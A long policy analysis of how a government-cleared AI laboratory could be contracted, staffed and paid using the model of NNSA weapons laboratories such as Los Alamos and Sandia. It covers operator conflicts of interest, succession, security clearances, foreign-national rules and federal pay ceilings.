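Triad had to give NNSA a plan for "aggressively self-identifying and resolving both organizational and employee conflicts of interest". The plan also binds Triad's parent organizations, and Triad must update its disclosures every year. If something changes between updates, Triad must tell the contracting officer as soon as it knows and normally has 60 days to supply the details. Honeywell's subsidiary runs a similar program at Sandia, where it is a priority to give employees an easy way to report possible conflicts.

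Triad must also protect other companies' confidential information and agree "not to appropriate such information to its own use". This information could be a supplier's drawings at a weapons laboratory, or a rival developer's unreleased model sent to an AI laboratory for testing. A researcher who saw why that model was good at mathematics would still know it after returning to the parent company, and there would be no copied file as evidence.

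Federal rules also bar an FFRDC from using its privileged information or its access to government facilities to compete with private firms. A cleared AI laboratory could not sell subscriptions to its model, and its operator's parent could not sell a product built on what the laboratory had learned. The rule is a minor nuisance for Honeywell, because it has no commercial nuclear weapons business, but it would affect almost everything a frontier AI developer does.

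Triad's contract bars it from using contract money to lobby Congress and sets rules for reporting foreign ownership, control or influence. Triad also needs NNSA's written approval to replace any of its three members. An AI developer with foreign investors, or one that expected to merge or sell shares to the public, would need to examine these terms early.

### Replacing the operator while the staff stay

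When an operator leaves Los Alamos, its obligations under the contract are "transferrable and assignable to the successor contractor". Triad inherited its predecessor's subcontracts, leases, permits, research agreements and lawsuits, so suppliers kept delivering to the new operator. The old operator remains liable for costs that the government refuses to reimburse. The contents list of Sandia's contract, NNSA's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* (2018), includes a clause with the same title as the Los Alamos one.

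The researchers are harder to transfer, because the government can require a new operator to offer them jobs but cannot make them accept. The Los Alamos contract penalizes Triad for removing or reassigning a key manager without approval during the first three years of the base term or, for a replacement, within three years of appointment. The penalty is three years of that manager's reimbursed salary and bonuses. This gives Triad a reason to leave good managers in place, but it does not stop a chief scientist from resigning to join a competitor.

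The successor clause would also worry an AI developer, because the most capable replacement would probably be a commercial rival, which would take over the laboratory's staff, code and working methods. A developer that foresaw this would keep its best methods out of the laboratory. Honeywell has much less to fear from losing Sandia, because the next operator would not inherit Honeywell's commercial business.

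### How three kinds of operator fared

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, for a fee of less than $10 million a year in its last years. The university gave physicists an employer they respected, but by the early 2000s the government had lost confidence in its management. In 2004 the laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, shut down Los Alamos after alleged safety and security incidents. The government put the contract up for competition for the first time.

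AT&T took neither a fee nor a profit in its 44 years at Sandia. It treated the work as a public service, but the arrangement needed an unusual company. AT&T could afford it because it was a regulated telephone monopoly with a secure income. Its successor, Lockheed Martin, did take a fee and was earning about $25 million a year from Sandia in 2014, according to GovConWire's *DOE Grants Lockheed 2-Year Sandia Labs Management Extension Ahead of Competition* (2014).

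The University of California kept its place at Los Alamos by joining Bechtel and two other companies to form Los Alamos National Security, or LANS. LANS beat a team from the University of Texas and Lockheed Martin. NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) is dated December 21, 2005, and LANS took over the following June. The university and Bechtel each appointed three members of the LANS board, which also had four independent members.

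LANS received a fee of about $79 million a year, on top of about $2.2 billion in costs. It also had to pay a New Mexico tax from which the university had been exempt. In September 2007, the laboratory's director announced that up to 2,500 people might lose their jobs because of an expected $350 million budget shortfall. The fee equaled nearly a quarter of that shortfall, which helps explain why some of the staff resented it.

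In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst at the government's underground repository in southern New Mexico and closed it for almost three years. Workers had packed the drum with an organic absorbent that reacted with the waste. NNSA withheld about 90 percent of the fee LANS could have earned that year. NNSA later reopened the contract to competition, and Triad took over in November 2018 for about half of LANS's starting fee.

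| Operator and laboratory | Period | Yearly fee | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Los Alamos | Last years before 2006 | Less than $10 million | Less than 0.5% |
| AT&T, Sandia | 1949 to 1993 | None | None |
| LANS, Los Alamos | From 2006 | About $79 million | About 3.6% |
| Triad, Los Alamos | Year to October 2025 | Up to $54.3 million | About 1.0% |
| Honeywell, Sandia | Fiscal 2020 | $38.6 million | About 1.0% |

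The figures for Triad and Honeywell include their fees for Strategic Partnership Projects, which add $3.6 million at Los Alamos and $11.2 million at Sandia. Triad's figure is the maximum it could earn, while Honeywell's is the amount it earned. NNSA's reference costs for Triad's fee are now far below what Los Alamos spends, so the table uses the laboratory's total budget of $5.28 billion.

This history gives little evidence that a bigger fee buys better management. LANS received about eight times the university's fee and still lost the contract. But one laboratory cannot prove much, especially when the University of California was part of all three of its operators. A fee does at least give NNSA something to withhold if an operator performs badly. AT&T, which took no fee, could not have been punished this way and apparently did not need to be.

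### Ten more years without a competition

Replacing the operator is the government's strongest threat, and NNSA has recently been reluctant to use it. It extended the contract of Honeywell's subsidiary at Sandia to April 2037 without inviting other offers. Defense Daily reported that NNSA valued the extra period at about $63.55 billion in a justification posted on November 23. This averages $6.4 billion a year. When Honeywell won the contract, the expected value was $2.6 billion a year, according to Universities Research Association's *NNSA Awards Sandia National Laboratories Management & Operating Contract*. If the extension lasts its full term, Honeywell will have managed Sandia for twenty years after a single competition.

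In its *Justification for Other Than Full and Open Competition* (2024), NNSA also proposed keeping Livermore's current operator without a competition, from September 2026 to September 2032, at an estimated cost of $26.2 billion. It gave uninterrupted operations as the reason.

The reluctance is reasonable. A competition takes years and unsettles thousands of people, and Honeywell's results gave NNSA little cause to look elsewhere. The company earned 97 percent of its available fee in fiscal 2020. But an operator that expects to stay until 2037 has less to lose from a poor year, and rival bidders have less reason to keep a team ready. Both problems would be worse for an AI laboratory, because few organizations could run one.

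NNSA still holds competitions at other sites. In February 2026, it asked for bids to run the Savannah River Site, a nuclear materials complex in South Carolina, and it gave the current operator only one more year while it chooses (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*).

NNSA may also change its contracts. Scott Pappano, its second-ranking official, said in early 2026 that he was "absolutely considering contracting differently", according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says*. He compared NNSA's contracts with those in naval shipbuilding, where he had worked and where fees drove the relationship. He also said he was a fan of the present management and operating contracts in some respects. His remarks are too general to show what an AI contract signed in a few years would look like, so anyone drafting one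 should ask NNSA what it would now do differently.

### A university, an industrial firm or an AI developer

A university can recruit researchers who would never apply to a defense company, and it has no model of its own to sell. The government also still accepts universities as operators. In July 2026 the Department of Energy signed a new five-year contract with a company formed with the University of Chicago, which has run Argonne National Laboratory under its current contract since 2006 (Bennet 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). But universities have not trained frontier models, and Los Alamos before 2006 shows the risk of leaving one in sole charge of a secret site.

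An industrial firm such as Honeywell or Bechtel knows how to build and guard a complex site and how to satisfy federal auditors, so it could manage the data center well. But it would have to hire nearly everyone who understood the research, and its reputation would not help much in recruiting them.

An AI developer has the staff and experience, but it is the only one of the three with a serious conflict of interest. It also has little reason to want the contract. The fee is trivial. Early knowledge of the government's methods and of rivals' models would be more valuable, but the rules forbid the developer to use it.

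The safest choice is therefore a joint venture led by a university or nonprofit institute, with an industrial partner to run the site. Triad shows that such a group can win and keep the contract for a weapons laboratory. The venture would hire researchers away from AI developers, and could license a starting model from one of them under a separate contract that settled who owned any weights derived from it. The laboratory would start more slowly than under an AI developer, perhaps much more slowly, and a government that feared losing a race might not accept the delay.

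If the government insisted on having the hypothetical developer as operator, the company would have to split in two, with separate owners and no promise that laboratory staff could return to jobs on the commercial side. The same management could not run the laboratory while also selling models outside it.

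## Recruiting and clearing the staff

Recruits to a weapons laboratory have to live near the site and wait months for a clearance, no matter which operator runs the laboratory. A cleared AI laboratory would impose the same conditions on people who already have good jobs at companies without them.

### Where recruits come from

The weapons laboratories train many of their own specialists because nobody else teaches nuclear weapons design. NNSA and its operators have generally hired people early in their careers and then offered them training and promotion, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. ClearanceJobs (2012), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, summarized the report.

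GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), the most detailed recent account, covers six operators with about 55,000 employees at seven sites, including both laboratories and factories. All six use internships or fellowships to find future staff, and three work with nearby colleges and universities. These programs can yield few hires. One operator now turns more than 30 interns a year into permanent employees, up from fewer than 10 in 2017.

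Postdoctoral posts work similarly. A researcher who has just finished a doctorate takes a fixed-term job, usually for two or three years, and the laboratory can then offer a permanent one. This gives the laboratory and the researcher time to assess each other, and the researcher can do unclassified work until a clearance comes through. An AI laboratory could easily copy this arrangement, but would need years to produce people who could lead a large training run.

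An AI laboratory would depend on mid-career hiring, which the weapons laboratories find difficult. Four of the six operators told GAO that they had few candidates for critical jobs above entry level. Some of their managers prefer experienced hires because they have little time to train new staff. The weapons laboratories struggle to find people with nuclear experience. An AI laboratory would know where the experienced people work, but would have to persuade them to leave.

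Location can make recruiting harder. Two operators said that a remote site or expensive housing put candidates off, and another blamed local crime and schools. Secret work also keeps people on site, although Sandia had telecommuting or remote-work agreements with nearly 4,000 of its roughly 14,000 employees. An AI laboratory near San Francisco could recruit people without asking their families to move, and that advantage might outweigh the savings from cheaper land at a desert site.

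Pensions used to keep staff at the laboratories for their whole careers. Los Alamos and Livermore staff belonged to the University of California's pension plan, but the companies that took over in 2006 and 2007 gave new recruits retirement savings accounts instead. Operators now compete for staff by offering more leave, flexible hours and help with student loans. One operator said such incentives helped it hire about 1,300 people in fiscal 2022, but student loan help is unlikely to attract a researcher who earns $2 million a year.

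Operators cannot always change these benefits quickly, because NNSA has to approve changes that would raise costs or set a precedent for other sites. NNSA aims to decide within 60 days of an official request, but one operator told GAO that a decision could take three to six months. NNSA did not formally track decision times, so the average was unknown.

### Research money that the director controls

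Each laboratory director has a research fund that also helps with recruitment. Under laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD), the laboratory adds a uniform charge to nearly all its work, including work for outside customers. The director spends the money on research that no program has commissioned. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), an order approved on August 5, lists attracting, keeping and developing staff as one of the fund's purposes.

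The federal field office approves the laboratory's overall plan at least every five years, but it does not have to approve individual projects. Projects normally last up to 36 months and must be relevant to the Department's missions. Individual researchers or small teams should propose "a significant number" of them. A physicist can therefore get money for an idea from the laboratory's own managers without waiting for federal approval. AI researchers would value that freedom, particularly if they had left a company where they could try an idea the same week.

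Congress caps the charge, in recent years at 7 percent for the weapons laboratories. Seven percent of Los Alamos's total budget of $5.28 billion would be about $370 million, but the actual maximum is lower because the calculation excludes major construction. A laboratory cannot use the fund to supplement an existing program. It can buy general-purpose equipment with the fund only if a project clearly needs it and the laboratory has none readily available.

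These limits would matter at an AI laboratory, where researchers would mainly request computing time. The director could fund salaries and small experiments, but not a new cluster of chips for general use. The operator should therefore reserve part of the laboratory's existing computing capacity for these projects. Otherwise, researchers will have funding but not the computing time to test their ideas.

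### Who accepts and who leaves

Candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of the operators' job offers from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022, according to GAO. NNSA considers a rate near 80 percent good. People who declined most often cited pay and benefits, the location, or a slow hiring process. Even so, the sites that plan by total staff numbers always reached at least 93 percent of their targets.

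Departures have varied more, with between 5.3 percent and just over 12 percent of an operator's staff leaving in a typical year from fiscal 2018 onward. The rate peaked in fiscal 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 8 percent in fiscal 2023. NNSA attributes the fall to the extra pay rises it allowed in 2022, but departures fell across government and industry at the same time, so the raises may have had little effect. Retirements account for between a quarter and more than half of departures.

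These rates are much lower than the 58 to 65 percent a year in professional and business services, the private category that GAO chose for comparison, but that category includes seasonal and temporary workers. When one operator counted its temporary staff, its rate more than doubled to about 25 percent.

The operators say they cannot match private companies' bonuses and stock options, and that people leave for better pay and more vacation. The evidence is weaker than it should be because NNSA did not ask operators for their exit survey results. GAO gives no separate attrition rate for computing or AI staff. The rate could be much higher than the overall 8 percent among the few hundred people who know how to train large models. In a later report, GAO recommended that NNSA analyze its science and engineering workforce.

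It would be misleading to treat 8 percent as a forecast for AI.

 A weapons designer has few other employers who want the same skills, while an AI researcher may have several offers at any time.

### One recruit's clearance

Suppose the operator hires an American engineer to train models on secret data. She has never held a clearance.

The operator must first show that a recruit's job requires access to Q-level secrets. It cannot request a clearance merely because one might be useful later. It also checks the recruit's citizenship, education and recent employment, and tests her for illegal drugs. An AI laboratory might not need a Q clearance for every job involving secrets, because AI research is not Restricted Data. An ordinary Top Secret clearance could cover much of the work, but ClearanceJobs (2025) describes the two clearances as roughly equivalent, so using it instead would not save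 much time.

**The application.** The applicant gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any arrests. An AI researcher may have dozens of foreign co-authors, and cannabis use that California permits can still count against her. Investigators sent back 2.9 percent of applications for correction in the spring of 2026, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee reform of government vetting.

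The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. Its investigators check an applicant's police, court and financial records, interview the applicant, and talk to colleagues and neighbors. The investigators do not decide whether to grant the clearance.

Department of Energy officials decide whether to grant a clearance by weighing those facts under national guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money troubles and dishonesty. The operator has no say in the decision, even when it badly needs the applicant. Refusals are rare, at least in the Defense Department's similar system. The head of its hearings office said in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations ended favorably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee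 (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). That figure excludes people who looked at the questionnaire and decided not to apply.

If officials cannot resolve their doubts about an applicant, they send her their reasons in writing. She can ask for a hearing before one of the Department's administrative judges, bring a lawyer and call witnesses. If she loses, she can go to an appeal panel. She has to persuade them that giving her access would not endanger national security. She cannot do the secret work in the meantime.

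**Continuous checks.** Once she has the clearance, automated systems search for new arrests, debts and other warning signs. She must also report certain events, including foreign travel. The Department now reinvestigates people only when it cannot resolve an alert or something they have reported. Its decisions on Top Secret-level reinvestigations of contractor staff fell from 307 in the first quarter of 2025 to 44 in the fourth.

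A few posts require more than a Q clearance. People who handle nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons-usable material must also join the Human Reliability Program, which involves yearly medical and psychological assessments, supervisor reviews, and random drug and alcohol tests. At an AI laboratory, the closest equivalent would be the small group of people who can copy unreleased weights or switch off a model's network controls. The program is good at detecting illness, drunkenness and severe strain, but a thief who shows none of these signs might pass every test.

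### How long it takes

The official averages cover different groups, and most leave out the slowest tenth of cases. All the figures below measure the time from the start of an application to the final decision.

| Group | Period | Cases counted | Average days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, initial Top Secret level | Fiscal 2024, range over four quarters | Fastest 90% | 144 to 174 | ClearanceJobs |
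| Department of Energy contractors, initial Top Secret level | 2025, two of the monthly averages | Fastest 90% | 153 and 187 | Information Security Oversight Office |
| Whole government, high-risk posts | April to June 2026, projected | Fastest 90% | About 146 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Defense Department contractors, initial Top Secret | Latest figures for fiscal 2026 | All | 243 | ClearanceJobs |

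The Department of Energy's average clearance time was 109 days in early 2023, according to ClearanceJobs, but a new recruit can now expect to wait five or six months, and possibly much longer. The government's target for high-risk posts is 75 days.

Investigations have become faster. Across government, the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations took an average of 67 days in the spring of 2026, down from 157 in the summer of 2025. The average for all cases was 82 days. But officials must then decide whether to grant clearance. For Defense Department contractors, ClearanceJobs reports that this decision takes an average of 126 days, compared with 97 for the investigation.

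A growing backlog could reverse the gains. DCSA had 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report gives a smaller increase, to 121,000, and neither document explains the difference. One cause of the growth is the continuous checks, which produced 27,000 alerts requiring follow-up by investigators, up from 9,000 a quarter earlier.

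The exact figures here are uncertain. GAO (2025) examined the clearance data that agencies send to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and found more than 60 percent of it unreliable.

The Department of Energy's contractors received 9,265 initial decisions at the Top Secret level in 2025, including 1,323 in December. These are counts of decisions, not of people who currently hold a Q clearance, but they give a useful idea of capacity. A thousand applications from a new AI laboratory would equal about 11 percent of a year's decisions, or nearly six weeks of work at the average rate. The system could absorb them, but other applicants would wait noticeably longer.

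The government has sped up clearance cases in particular regions before. In 2018 it sent extra investigators to regions with many pending cases, including the area around Los Alamos (ClearanceJobs, 2018). Investigators travel less this way because many applicants, and the colleagues and neighbors they interview, live close together. An AI laboratory could ask for the same help, but it should also ask for more officials to decide the cases.

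### Work without a clearance

An engineer does not have to wait six months for a final vetting decision before starting work. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through federal vetting start before the final decision, based on reports from about half of agencies. Officials make a preliminary decision after checking the application, fingerprints and the most useful records. For high-risk posts, the preliminary decision took an average of 24 days in spring 2026.

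A preliminary decision lets someone start a job but does not give them access to classified material. At a weapons laboratory, an uncleared recruit can do unclassified science, take training courses or write software on open networks. The laboratories have plenty of unclassified work because they also study subjects like climate, materials and medicine.

An AI laboratory would have to deliberately create unclassified work for recruits awaiting clearance. If the government classified everything about training models, these recruits would have almost nothing to do. A better plan would give the laboratory an open building, where recruits could study published models, write general-purpose tools and develop tests that contained no secrets. They could move into the secure building as their clearances arrived.

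Waiting for clearances would still be expensive. If 200 of the invented developer's 300 best-paid people are citizens who need a clearance, paying them at their present rate for six months would cost $200 million, most of it in shares, before they could do the work the laboratory wants them for.

Recruits who already hold a clearance avoid most of this delay. The Defense Department takes up to two days to accept a cleared person who moves between its organizations. The Department of Energy also accepts other agencies' vetting, although some of the department's projects require further review, according to ClearanceJobs. An AI laboratory would therefore be tempted to fill its first posts with former military and intelligence staff, who could start quickly but might never have trained a frontier model.

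### Citizenship

Only U.S. citizens can hold a Q clearance, so permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. Naturalized citizens and citizens with a second nationality are eligible, although officials examine their foreign ties.

A 1995 executive order makes a narrow exception for noncitizens with rare skills. If there is a compelling reason, an agency can give such a person limited access to classified information for a specific program. The information must be of a kind the United States could share with the person's country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. This access is not a Q clearance. It might help an AI laboratory bring in a handful of British or Canadian researchers, but it was not designed for hundreds of people.

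Los Alamos was more flexible during the war. Enrico Fermi worked on the bomb project while he was still an Italian citizen, and a British team joined the laboratory in 1943 and 1944. The government accepted the security risk because it thought it needed their knowledge. One member of the British team, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, which helps explain why officials are stricter today.

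Foreign nationals still work at the weapons laboratories, mainly on unclassified research. The laboratory must approve each person's access in advance, and a security plan can limit the buildings, computers and subjects open to them. Many are postdoctoral researchers, who can publish and build a career in open science but cannot move to a weapons post unless they become citizens.

The rules on foreign nationals have recently become stricter. Since April 2025, federal law has generally barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic parts of the weapons laboratories unless the government grants a waiver. In February 2026 the Department of Energy issued a new intelligence order that covers its program for foreign nationals' access and how to settle disputes about it. GovWin's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026) reports that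 laboratory operators have to accept the order's requirements in their contracts without changes. GovWin also expects contractors to spend more on documenting their dealings with foreigners.

These rules would hurt an AI laboratory more than they hurt Sandia. Many leading AI researchers came to the United States as students, often from China or India. Frontier AI developers do not generally publish their researchers' citizenship, so the share who could qualify for a clearance is uncertain. The invented developer's one-third share of noncitizens is an assumption, and a real company's share could easily be much higher or lower.

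The government can also restrict foreigners' access to AI without creating a laboratory or a clearance. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. By July, the White House was deciding which organizations could use certain restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC's sources (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but the sources disputed that.

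A company that stays private to keep its foreign researchers may only delay losing them. If the government ordered the company to restrict foreign nationals' access, those researchers could lose access to their work in a day, without the planning that a new laboratory would allow.

### The invented developer's first year

This example assumes that all 1,000 US citizens in the hypothetical developer's 1,500 Q-level posts are willing to apply for a clearance, that none already has one, and that the operator submits every application on the first day. It also assumes, optimistically, that the secure buildings are ready.

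The published averages suggest that, of 1,000 people, about half would have a clearance after six months and roughly nine in ten after a year. If the Defense Department's refusal rate of 2 percent applied, officials would turn down about 20 people, and about 80 would still be waiting at the end of the year.

| Time since application | Cleared | Citizens still waiting | Refused | Noncitizens without access | Share of the 1,500 posts with a cleared person |
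|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| Six months | About 500 | About 500 | Few | 500 | About 33% |
| Twelve months | About 900 | About 80 | About 20 | 500 | About 60% |

Most of the 1,000 recruits could start unclassified work in or soon after the first month, once they had a preliminary decision, but the secret work would have no staff at first. To start it sooner, the government could use the few recruits who already had clearances from earlier jobs, or ask officials to process the 100 most important applications first.

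The assumption that everyone is willing to apply for a clearance is probably the weakest. If only 80 percent agreed, the lowest acceptance rate the weapons operators reported for their job offers, about 400 people would have clearances after six months and 720 after a year. Those operators made offers to people who had applied for a government-funded job. The developer's staff chose a private company, so the share who agree could be lower than 80 percent.

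Departures would then leave some posts without a cleared occupant at all times. At a rate of 8 percent a year, the laboratory would lose 120 of its 1,500 people annually. If each replacement waited six months for a clearance, about 60 people at any time would be unable to see the secret work. The operator could reduce this number by starting applications for likely successors early, but the rule that each clearance must match a real need limits how many it could start.

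The 500 noncitizens would be the larger loss. If they are spread evenly across pay levels, they include 100 of the 300 best-paid people. Permanent residents can generally apply for citizenship after five years, or three if they are married to a citizen. Those on temporary visas must first become permanent residents, which can take many years for people born in India or China. Few of the 500 would qualify in time to help with the laboratory's first models.

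Most would therefore stay with the commercial company or leave for a competitor, possibly one abroad, taking with them what they know about training the developer's models. Those who stayed could work on unclassified products, but their cleared colleagues could no longer discuss the most advanced research with them. For a team that had worked together for years, this could do more damage than losing the people who left.

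Congress could create a separate clearance for AI work, open to citizens of close allies whose own governments had done full background checks on them. That would help British and Canadian researchers but not the many who come from India or China. The government could do more by limiting the number of posts that require a clearance. If only work on the newest weights and the most sensitive training methods required one, the developer might need 750 cleared posts instead of 1,500. With the same share of noncitizens, 250 people would lose their present jobs rather than 500, and the laboratory would wait for half as many clearances.

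## Setting pay under federal cost rules

Even with fewer cleared posts, the laboratory would want most of the invented developer's 300 best-paid people, who each earn $2 million a year. Federal cost rules allow an operator to pay them that much, but the government will reimburse their pay only up to a limit, and the operator has to cover the rest.

Shire and Buchanan (2026), in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, remind federal contractors that pay above the limit is still a cost, but one they must exclude from everything they bill to the government. A manufacturer can cover that cost from commercial sales. Triad has little to draw on except its fee, so a limit on reimbursement is close to a limit on what it can pay.

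### What counts as reasonable

Section 31.205-6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the federal government's purchasing rulebook, requires pay to be reasonable for the work. The current text is in the rewritten Part 31, *FAR Overhaul*. Officials can judge whether pay is reasonable by comparing it with pay at other firms, especially firms of the same size, in the same industry and area, that do similar work for customers outside government. In practice, an operator matches its jobs to those in salary surveys and shows the contracting officer how its pay compares.

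Whether pay is reasonable then depends on which firms are in the survey. For an AI researcher, $2 million is far too high by the standards of other national laboratories, but it may be ordinary at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general survey of technology companies would give a figure somewhere in between that fits nobody well, because it would mix people who train frontier models with people who improve a retailer's search page. The sponsor and the operator should therefore agree on the comparison group before they sign the contract, though agreeing on what is reasonable does not make a cost allowable if the rules forbid it.

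The government reimburses a bonus only if the operator promised it before the work began or has paid such bonuses so consistently that staff could count on them. If a director wanted to reward a team on the spot for finishing a difficult training run, the operator would have to pay from its own funds unless a plan already existed. An operator that overhauls its pay scales without giving the contracting officer a chance to review them also loses any presumption that the new pay is allowable. A laboratory could therefore respond to a rival's job offer over a weekend, as an AI company can, only if its approved plan already allowed for it.

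### The rule for laboratory operators

The Department of Energy has its own supplement to the FAR, the DEAR. For management and operating contracts, DEAR 970.3102-05-6 adopts the FAR's principles and adds some of its own. In FindLaw's text, current to January 2025, the operator generally sets individual salaries. The Department controls pay by approving the operator's policies and job classifications and authorizing the total available for raises.

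Highly paid people are an exception. The contracting officer sets a pay threshold for each contract and must approve the pay of anyone who earns more than that if Department cost-type contracts reimburse at least half of the person's pay. Only salary and cash bonuses count toward the threshold.

At an AI laboratory, this formula would have the odd result of exempting researchers from individual pay approval when most of their income came from outside the government. Suppose the operator paid a researcher $2 million in cash and the government reimbursed $695,000 of it, which is about the most that the ceiling described below allows. The government's share would be 35 percent, so the researcher's pay would not need individual approval. A colleague with a fully reimbursed salary of $500,000 would need approval if the threshold were below that amount. An AI contract should require the operator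 to disclose every payment that a parent company makes to laboratory staff, whatever share the government reimburses.

### The ceiling

Pay can be reasonable and still exceed the limit Congress has set. A December 2013 law capped reimbursement for any one contractor employee's pay at $487,000 a year, adjusted annually. This was roughly half the previous limit, which had risen above $950,000. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) gives a cap of $671,000 for 2025, and Shire and Buchanan calculate $695,000 for 2026.

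Shire and Buchanan calculated the 2026 ceiling by raising the 2025 figure in line with the Employment Cost Index, a federal measure of what employers spend on pay and benefits. The index rose 3.5 percent over the year to September 2025, from 167.0 to 172.905. Their figure is a consultancy's calculation, but the formula leaves little room for an official figure to differ. DCAA, the Defense Department's contract audit agency, sent its auditors a memo about the 2025 ceiling in December 2024. Shire and Buchanan had seen no equivalent for 2026 when they published in January, and they suspected that a government shutdown had delayed it.

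The index covers all civilian workers, so the ceiling follows the pay of nurses and electricians as much as that of engineers. The ceiling rose 29 percent between 2019 and 2026. Pay for leading AI researchers has grown far faster, and the formula has no provision for closing the gap.

Wages, salary, bonuses, deferred pay and employer contributions to a retirement savings account all count toward the ceiling. The FAR's definition does not include health insurance or contributions to a traditional pension, which pays a fixed income for life. An operator could therefore offer a generous pension on top of $695,000 in salary, if officials found the whole package reasonable. But the contracting officer has to approve pension changes, and an income that starts at 65 would probably not sway a 30-year-old researcher with a competing offer.

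Which employees the ceiling covers depends on the date of the contract. The Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration put the 2013 law into the FAR through an interim rule on June 24, 2014, and made it final in September 2016, according to the Federal Register (2016). The ceiling applies to every employee under contracts awarded since the interim rule. Older Department of Energy contracts are subject to an earlier limit that applies only to senior executives, meaning the five highest-paid managers at a headquarters or major division.

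Livermore's operator took over in 2007, under an older contract than those at Los Alamos and Sandia. As the FAR is written, a Livermore scientist outside top management could be exempt from the ceiling, although the pay would still have to be reasonable and fit the approved pay program. NNSA's plan to keep that operator until 2032 may have ended this exemption, depending on the terms of the extension and how NNSA's lawyers treat it. Anyone considering putting an AI program inside Livermore would need to check whether the exemption still applies. A new laboratory with a new contract would not have it.

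### Shares and options

The invented developer's top 300 people receive three-quarters of their pay in shares, and the FAR treats two common forms of share pay very differently. A grant of a fixed number of shares can be an allowable cost, valued at the market price on the first day the number is known. If the share price later triples, the researcher keeps the gain and the government pays nothing more.

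Pay based on changes in the share price is unallowable. This includes stock options, stock appreciation rights (which pay the employee any rise in the price), and phantom stock (which tracks the value of shares without giving the employee ownership). Payments based on dividends are also unallowable.

Any shares given to laboratory staff would have to come from the operator's parent company. If the parent were an AI developer, taxpayers would be buying its stock for people who are supposed to be independent of it. The cost rules allow this up to the pay ceiling, but a sponsor worried about conflicts of interest should not allow it.

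The operator could replace the shares with cash, but the FAR also disallows payments made "in lieu of" an option or similar benefit that would itself have been unallowable. This rule should not affect an ordinary high salary. However, if a recruit gave up options to join, and her offer letter described $1.5 million a year as compensation for them, an auditor would have a good argument for refusing the whole sum. The operator should justify the salary by the market for her skills and leave the options out of the letter.

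The buyer of a company often promises bonuses to key staff who stay for two or three years. The government does not reimburse these bonuses if the employer introduces the plan because of the change in control or ownership. It also does not reimburse special payments, beyond normal severance, to people who lose their jobs after such a change. If a government turned the invented developer into a laboratory, its own rules could therefore bar reimbursement for the bonuses usually used to keep researchers.

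### A rulebook in the middle of a rewrite

These rules are changing, which makes contracts harder to draft. Executive Order 14275 started a rewrite of the entire FAR in 2025. Agencies first adopted new text through class deviations, which let them depart from the published regulation while formal rulemaking proceeds. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore) reports that the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, plans 12 proposed rules to make the changes permanent and has issued the first four.

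The Department and NNSA have both adopted the rewritten Part 31. The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-56 Class Deviation to DEAR Part 931* (2026), a June 24 notice, changed one part of the Department's supplement to match. A statute sets the ceiling, so the rewrite could move it to a different paragraph but not raise it.

The pay rule for laboratory operators also has a new number. The Department of Energy renumbered sections whose numbers contained two dashes, and Lexaris' *48 CFR Part 970* lists the rule as 970.3102-506. The Department's August 2026 order still cites the old number. A careful drafter would write the substance of each pay rule into the contract to avoid later disputes about which paragraph the parties meant.

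### What federal officials approve

That order is the Department of Energy's Order 350.1A, *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs* (2026). Deputy Secretary James Danly signed it on August 5. Its stated aims include giving contractors flexibility and helping them attract and keep skilled people.

Under the order, the contracting officer approves the design of an operator's pay program at the start of the contract, including any policies borrowed from a parent company. The officer must then review how the program works at least once during the contract, and within two years if a new operator has taken over. A single review could therefore satisfy the order for a ten-year contract with one operator. AI pay has changed greatly in less than ten years, so the sponsor of an AI laboratory would want more frequent reviews, at least to check whether the laboratory could still hire.

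Before the government reimburses the pay of the laboratory's top official and the key personnel named in the contract, the contracting officer must approve their starting pay and every later change. Any incentive plan needs the same approval. In each case, the senior federal official responsible for the laboratory must agree first. An AI laboratory's contract should name its chief scientist and the heads of its main research teams as key personnel for the sake of continuity, but a raise for any of them would then need two federal approvals. Nothing in the order prevents the sponsor from setting a deadline of about a week for these decisions. Without a deadline, a rival could hire the person while approval was pending.

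The August order replaced a version from February 2020 that was part of a more hands-on system. Contracts from that period typically require the operator to submit a yearly plan for raises, backed by salary surveys, and to compare its benefits with those of other employers every few years. An operator whose benefits are worth over 5 percent more than the comparison group's may have to propose a way to reduce them. The new order's requirements addressed directly to contractors cover only drug testing and employee assistance programs, such as counseling.

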